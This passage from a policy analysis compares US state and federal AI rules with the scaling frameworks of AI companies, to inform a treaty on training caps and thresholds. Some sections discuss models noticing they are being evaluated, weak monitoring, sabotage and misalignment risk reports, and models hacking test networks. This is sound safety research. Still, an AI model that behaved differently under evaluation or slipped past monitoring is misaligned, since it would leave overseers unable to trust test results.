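All three laws let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal rule, which is a domestic form of mutual recognition. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Once a developer tells the office that it intends to use the federal standard, meeting that standard satisfies California's incident reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates state law.

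If Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours, California could accept that rule in place of its own, and Osprey's developer would then report only to the federal agency. New York could do the same but would want a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois would accept the federal rule only if federal law also required independent audits and dealt with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. But Illinois's agency must designate federal rules that qualify, while the other two states may choose whether to do so. A developer that follows the designated rules also satisfies the whole Illinois Act, whereas in the other states it satisfies only the part on incidents.

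Recognition extends furthest in Illinois because the conditions are strictest there. A treaty could sensibly follow this pattern if one country's certificate could let a developer train in another. The parties could accept each other's incident reports after a fairly simple comparison, but they should accept certificates only if the tests, auditor independence and safeguards also match. Otherwise, developers would apply to whichever government had the easiest test.

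The domestic clauses also show how to end recognition. California and New York must withdraw recognition of a federal incident-reporting rule if it no longer meets their conditions, and developers then send their reports to the state again. Withdrawing recognition of a certificate under a treaty could make a training run illegal partway through, so the treaty would have to say what happens to runs already under way. The safest rule would be to pause them until another authorised body has reviewed the evidence.

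A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would apply the idea across borders. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would satisfy one of the bill's duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56, the codes-of-practice provision of the EU's AI Act. Illinois would then be relying on European standards without a treaty. This works between friendly governments that can read each other's rules and punish the same companies. It would be harder between rivals, because each would also be judging the other's laboratories.

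### A stop order without a public threshold

While the states were refining their disclosure laws, the federal government stopped a model without using any public threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and then a process through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a qualifying model before sharing it with trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

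Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. It applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. An online service can't easily check its users' nationality, so a ban on foreigners can amount to a ban on everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By late June OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

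Commentators with quite different politics called the result de facto licensing, including Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the progressive Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it.

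This approach lets officials act within days on a danger that no legislator foresaw, and a developer can't train its model to do badly on a test it has never seen. The order also targets a capability rather than a measure of size, as Newsom had wanted. But a developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and after the fact, and reports Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and without a published threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were responding to the model or to the company.

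This suspicion would be much worse between states. If an American official told China that a Chinese model had failed a secret American test, China would have no reason to believe it. A treaty could keep the test questions secret from developers but publish the abilities being tested, the pass mark and the deadline for a decision. Experts from several parties would jointly write and hold the questions, so that no government could invent a failure or prepare its own model for the test.

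### Three federal bills

Congress is considering more formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in when the government would step in.

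The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on intervention after an evaluation. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, seven weeks after the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft they took it from. The draft already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore go ahead by default, without knowing exactly what would lead the government to stop it.

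Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses that default for release. The developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, so a delay by the regulator would keep the model off the market. This is closer to a cap, but it applies late. By the time Osprey's developer asked for approval, it would have spent its $290 million and have a finished model that someone could steal. The rule also would not affect a company that wants the model only for its own research.

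The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to controlling the pace of development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit needs a starting point as well as a rate. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rival's scores 154. If each developer may improve on its own best model by 10 points a year, the rival can never catch up unless the leader slows down. If every developer instead faces the same ceiling, starting at 174 and rising by 10 points a year, a rival that improves by 16.6 points a year reaches it in about three years.

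The leading company would prefer the individual limits, and so would a leading state. A state that was behind would probably refuse to sign a treaty that kept it there. The common ceiling is therefore more realistic for an agreement between rivals, although it would require the leader to give up its advantage.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. At 16.6 points a year, the record would rise by about 25 points in that time, and developers would have a reason to hurry. A treaty would have the same problem between signature and the first certificate, so its parties should agree to a temporary freeze on larger training runs for that period.

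### From disclosure to permission

Disclosure laws can supply some of the evidence needed for a cap. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law as a response to the dilemma that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait. Requiring companies to report builds up evidence in the meantime. In a tiered treaty, a body deciding whether to allow training above 10²⁷ FLOP could start by reviewing the incidents, test results and failed safeguards that developers had reported for models between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The parties could agree on a minimum reporting period in one tier before anyone applied for the next. They would have to require full results, since the state laws mostly require summaries, and include developers like Osprey's.

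New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains nothing about the safety of a model. Neither law gives officials an express power to refuse a complete statement, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than a licence. Both states set the fine for failing to file at $1,000 a day. A large company that trained a model of Osprey's size over 90 days without filing would owe $90,000, or about 0.03 per cent of the cost of the computing.

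A treaty could use the same form with different contents. Each government would register every training run above a certain size, listing its location, chips and planned compute, and would wait for the treaty body's answer before starting. Registration alone would be a good first step for states that aren't ready to accept a cap, because it would show whether they declare their runs honestly while the stakes are still low.

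A treaty shouldn't copy the US laws' lack of a procedure for contesting coverage, because under a cap a mistake about coverage could stop a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers would need a quick way to challenge a count of their compute, even if the treaty didn't let them dispute whether a model of that size was dangerous.

The state laws offer almost no guidance on how to regulate governments that develop AI models. In New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must be a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. All three laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Department of Defense trained Osprey itself, it would not have to file even the model's release date in New York or Illinois.

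## Capability levels and if-then commitments in company frameworks

California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks but let each company choose its own capability thresholds and judge when a model has reached one.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise to put given safeguards in place once a model shows a given capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), the standard account, was written by Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic. It recommends these commitments as a way to prepare for dangers that don't exist yet without needlessly slowing the technology. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) included a promise to delay releasing the model if necessary. The commitment requires little of a company until the capability appears, so people who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on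 what to do then.

A complete commitment has five parts. Heron's developer might fill them in like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Heron gives serious help to someone with a science degree who wants to make a biological weapon |
| Test | 20 novices attempt a harmless version of the work with Heron, and 20 others attempt it with only a search engine |
| Safety margin | The developer acts if Heron raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, although it thinks real danger starts at 30 |
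| Safeguard | Filters that block dangerous questions, and security against theft of the parameters |
| Consequence | No release until the safeguards work |

The margin is necessary because tests like this are imprecise. Suppose eight of the 20 novices with Heron succeed, as do four of the 20 without it. The difference of 20 points has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20), or about 14 points. The 95 per cent range runs from −8 to +48 points, so Heron could be useless to a weapon-maker or well past the danger point. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 11 and 29 points, and the developer would know that it had to act.

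A margin also has to cover how much models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. For Heron, the developer would have had to show that even a model with 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute would stay below the threshold. A year later, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques, and it dropped the number. A treaty with tiers ten times apart would require forecasting across an even larger increase in compute.

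### Pledges in Seoul and Washington

If-then commitments first became international in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to check them.

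The Seoul promise resembles a cap because it covers development as well as release. It spread this kind of company framework widely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting one.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also a voluntary pledge, so breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. A large developer could make such a pledge enforceable in California by copying it into its published framework, at least until the developer revised that framework.

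### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table uses the 2025 editions of those two.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control |
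| Levels | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | "High" and "Critical" for each danger | "Critical capability levels", with an earlier alert |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | A plan for each threshold, and a risk report every three to six months | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tighter security, and a written safety case before release |
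| If rivals lack safeguards | Keeps its own plan, but not its stricter recommendations | May relax its requirements, on conditions | May not adopt the measures |

Capability levels differ between companies. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking skills that would make a model Critical under OpenAI's framework would not reach any threshold in Anthropic's.

Executives make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other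 companies' models already pose.

### When a rival has no safeguards

OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as industry-wide recommendations, and its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under either policy, one company's weak safeguards could lead its competitors to adopt weaker safeguards too.

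Anthropic's clauses instead add duties when conditions are good. They concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards or delay until it can. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

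These clauses don't require a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is both likely and dangerous. Anthropic reserves the right to pause in that situation but doesn't promise to.

The clauses also depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Suppose Heron's developer and a competitor each promise to be strict once they have strong evidence that the other is. If both start out strict and each can see that the other is, they will stay strict, but if both start out lax, they can stay lax indefinitely without breaking their promises.

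A treaty can solve this problem by starting every party's duties on the same day and having inspectors supply the evidence. Governments will probably still want a right to relax their own duties if a rival cheats. The treaty body should decide whether a rival has cheated, because a government that wants a larger model has an incentive to conclude that it has.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

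Anthropic made stronger commitments until 2026. The October 2024 update to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 edition allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough from the next capability threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place.

The complete rewrite of 24 February 2026 replaced that rule with a list of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

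Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, and now focuses on the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

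On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The episode is also a warning about unilateral caps, because the company that published the first of these frameworks withdrew its pledge after about two and a half years, before competition had forced the choice it feared.

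### How two thresholds changed

Anthropic also redefined two of its capability thresholds.

| Threshold | Earlier wording | Wording in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced weapons | March 2025: AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons | AI that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to create and use a new chemical or biological weapon |
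| AI research | February 2026: AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation |

Anthropic's weapons threshold used to depend on how much a model helped, and now depends on whether it can replace a missing expert. Anthropic has in mind a team that has recent PhDs and millions of dollars but lacks one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording is broader in that it covers groups smaller than a state programme, but narrower in that the model must make up for the missing expert from design through to use. A model that only sped up work the team could already do might have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one.

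In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the AI research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

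Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this requires of researchers. Improving methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling output with the same compute requires nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times at the start of a doubling, and perhaps ten times after several months, because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. A threshold set at twice the productivity would therefore have taken effect long before one set at twice the pace.

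The July change also established that a laboratory reaches the threshold only if its overall pace of progress rises. Suppose its models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, just as they did before AI helped with the research, but would now gain only 6 without that help because other sources of progress are running out. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the laboratory has not reached the threshold.

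Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that this hasn't begun. That is a fair reason, but the laboratory in the example already depends on AI for most of its progress, and its managers may struggle to follow what the AI is doing. Anthropic's planned safeguards at this threshold are partly a response to that danger, which the July wording doesn't cover.

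### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its initial public offering that it had met the AI research threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the threshold |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in its August risk report |
| August | The public report puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | The first share filing warns that Anthropic may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
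| 2 November | An amended filing says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes its reviews |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold by itself |
| 10 November | A further filing says Anthropic has met the threshold |
| 19 November | The shares go on sale |
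| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filings. In the final one, Anthropic bases the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Allowing forecasts makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

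The August report shows how hard it was to judge whether the factor exceeded two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

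METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, reads the evidence differently and thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. On Anthropic's internal capability index, progress in the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before.

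Anthropic revised the threshold and, by a week later, may have crossed it. There is no evidence that it made the change to avoid the consequences, and four months later it declared the threshold met, just before a share sale, when it had commercial reasons not to. Still, a treaty shouldn't let any party redefine a limit it is about to reach.

### What followed from the announcement

The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report. The company's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious conduct by people or other AI systems. It also includes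 an internal system that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find ways around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed a goal of this kind, for its biological-weapons filters, on 6 October, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

The plan doesn't include a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped general releases on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic chose to be more careful than its policy requires, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. During the pause, it can also keep using its models internally, where they do the research that the threshold is about.

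Some of the policy's strictest duties may not be in force yet. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead, and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted report, both apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic says its overall progress has met the threshold but its newest released model has not. If no single model qualifies, Anthropic could argue that those duties do not yet apply. Treaty drafters could avoid this gap by attaching the duties to the developer as soon as it meets a threshold by any route.

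Critics object to the AI race itself. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a public statement, led by their own organisation, that condemned Anthropic's risk-taking. The statement came out the day before a share sale that raised more than $81 billion, and over 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, separately attacked Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

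Amodei defends taking part in AI development. Many companies can now build powerful AI, so he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully they train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing or required to hold a model back. A developer that left the field would give up its influence over these factors. The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify letting a developer decide for itself when to hold a model back. It is a better argument for common rules, and Amodei has called for legislation.

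### What tests can establish

Tests are most convincing when a model succeeds at something dangerous. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and the models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

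The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's own Critical rating for both models. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The test falls a little short of that because it used one simulated network with nobody defending it, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also turned off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Even so, a model that succeeds every time in this test is clearly in the highest tier or very close to it.

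The test can't distinguish these models from stronger ones because they already succeed on every attempt. A treaty body would need a harder network before it could define another tier, and it would have little time to build one. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the hardest one.

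A model's failure on a capability test is weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Anthropic admitted that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. In February 2026 it also said that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In May 2025 it had also applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

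Tests of a model's intentions are even less reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight steps that the danger from misaligned models is low, starting with the claim that they probably lack strong hidden abilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

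A safety case that depends on limited abilities gets weaker with every new model. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Models can also tell when someone may be testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can't assume so. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. Statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate of bad behaviour as three divided by the number of clean runs, which here is 0.3 per cent. If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't,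 and its rate of bad behaviour in that situation could be as high as 7.5 per cent.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support current talk of auditing and verifying safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and training may have only taught models to do well on the usual tests. A treaty's certifying body could still use tests to keep a model out of a lower tier, because success at hacking or weapons work is hard to fake.

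### Taking the judgement away from the developer

A treaty should include all five parts of an if-then commitment, but the parties would have to settle them before anyone applied for a certificate. Companies leave several of them open. Anthropic, for example, says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough. If the parties can't agree on a test for a tier, they should keep that tier closed.

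The treaty should also allow a threshold to apply based on a forecast, as Anthropic's did. Each developer could file its expected scores and rate of progress with the treaty body, which would later compare them with the results. A developer that repeatedly forecast too low would have to accept a wider safety margin next time. These comparisons would also help with Anthropic's earlier problem of setting a buffer, because they would show how inaccurate such forecasts usually are.

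When the evidence is unclear, the right default is to treat a model as being in the higher tier until someone can show otherwise, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could do this because the extra safeguards were a fairly light burden. A government would resist far more if the rule blocked its project, so it would need to have accepted the rule in advance.

Outside review is worth copying, but with more independent reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They see almost everything and may publish their disagreements, but not confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR did win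 the right to reveal whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A treaty's inspectors should have the same right, so that governments can tell how much of a verdict rests on evidence they can't see.

METR (2026) had earlier concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. That judgement did not bind Anthropic, because the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under a treaty, an equivalent finding would have to block the certificate.

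Anthropic's staff provide one more check, which a state could easily remove. The company shares its unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. A government can classify the same kind of report from its own laboratory and prosecute anyone who discusses it. A treaty would therefore need a protected way for scientists to report to the international body, but it couldn't rely on many of them daring to use it.

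## Revising thresholds as the technology changes

A threshold in FLOP goes out of date in two ways. Developers can afford more computation each year, so more models exceed it. They also find better training methods, so a model of the same ability needs less computation and can fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

### How fast a number ages

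The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a threshold is set at the compute of the largest training run, the largest run about 17 months later would use ten times the threshold.

The effect of better methods follows from a short formula:

years until the compute needed falls tenfold = ln 10 / ln (yearly improvement)

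*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the common estimate that methods improve threefold a year. At that rate, the formula gives 2.30/1.10, or 2.1 years, for the compute needed to reach a given ability to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

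A more recent estimate is that better methods improve models each year by as much as multiplying training compute by about six would, which is twice the common estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) scores models on a single scale, on which ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Adding 1 to the natural logarithm of compute raises a model's score by 0.168 units, while better methods raise the best models' scores by 0.297 units a year. Getting that yearly gain from compute alone would require adding 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, to the logarithm, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about six.

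| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7 times | 4.4 years |
| Common estimate | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Same paper, models with the most efficient methods | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 1 year (range 7 months to 2.1 years) |

The last row matters most for a cap, because a developer trying to get the most from limited compute will use the best methods available. But its range is so wide that the calculations below use six.

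Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $139 million today. After 1.3 years, the same result would take a tenth of the computation, and with the lower price of computation it would cost about $10 million.

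A cap might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more as training runs grow, so some of the apparently steady progress in methods may come from larger runs. That part would stop if training runs stopped growing. But AI that automates research could speed up the search for better methods. Nobody can be sure which effect would be stronger, so a treaty can't assume that methods will always improve at the same rate.

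### Who can change the number in Europe

The EU's AI Act targets the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as training runs grow, whereas a cap on a particular ability should fall as methods improve. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

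The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole text. Under Article 97, it first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke the power before the term ends.

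Governments have pressed the European Commission to revise its threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later it still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). No delegated act changing the threshold appears to be public as of early December 2026.

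The procedure is quick once the Commission has decided to act, so it doesn't explain the delay. Even a full amendment of the Act, which changed far more than one number, took less than eight months. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the final regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026.

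### California's yearly review

In California only the legislature can change the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and input from companies, academics and others. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. The definition should also cover models "at the frontier", so the department, like the EU in its own review, will mainly look for reasons to raise the threshold.

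Like the vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an earlier version of SB 53 would have given officials more power. It would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed that power, along with several other provisions, to address opponents' concerns.

The first review is under way. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports listed no finished report in August. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the threshold in January 2028 at the earliest. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in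 each house.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Better training methods would not weaken such a cap the way they weaken a compute threshold, because it depends on what the AI is doing. But inspectors would have to find out how much of the research people still do, which is harder than counting chips.

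### How treaties change their limits

A treaty's ordinary route to change is an amendment, which each state must ratify and which binds only the states that do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, adds a faster procedure called an adjustment. Its Article 2(9) works in four steps:

1. Expert panels assess the science, and a party proposes a change based on their findings.
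2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change as a last resort, according to the *Montreal Protocol*.
4. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it. Under the text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

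The two-thirds majority must also include enough of the states most affected. At first, the states in that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment replaced that test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries that qualified for lighter duties and one among all the other parties.

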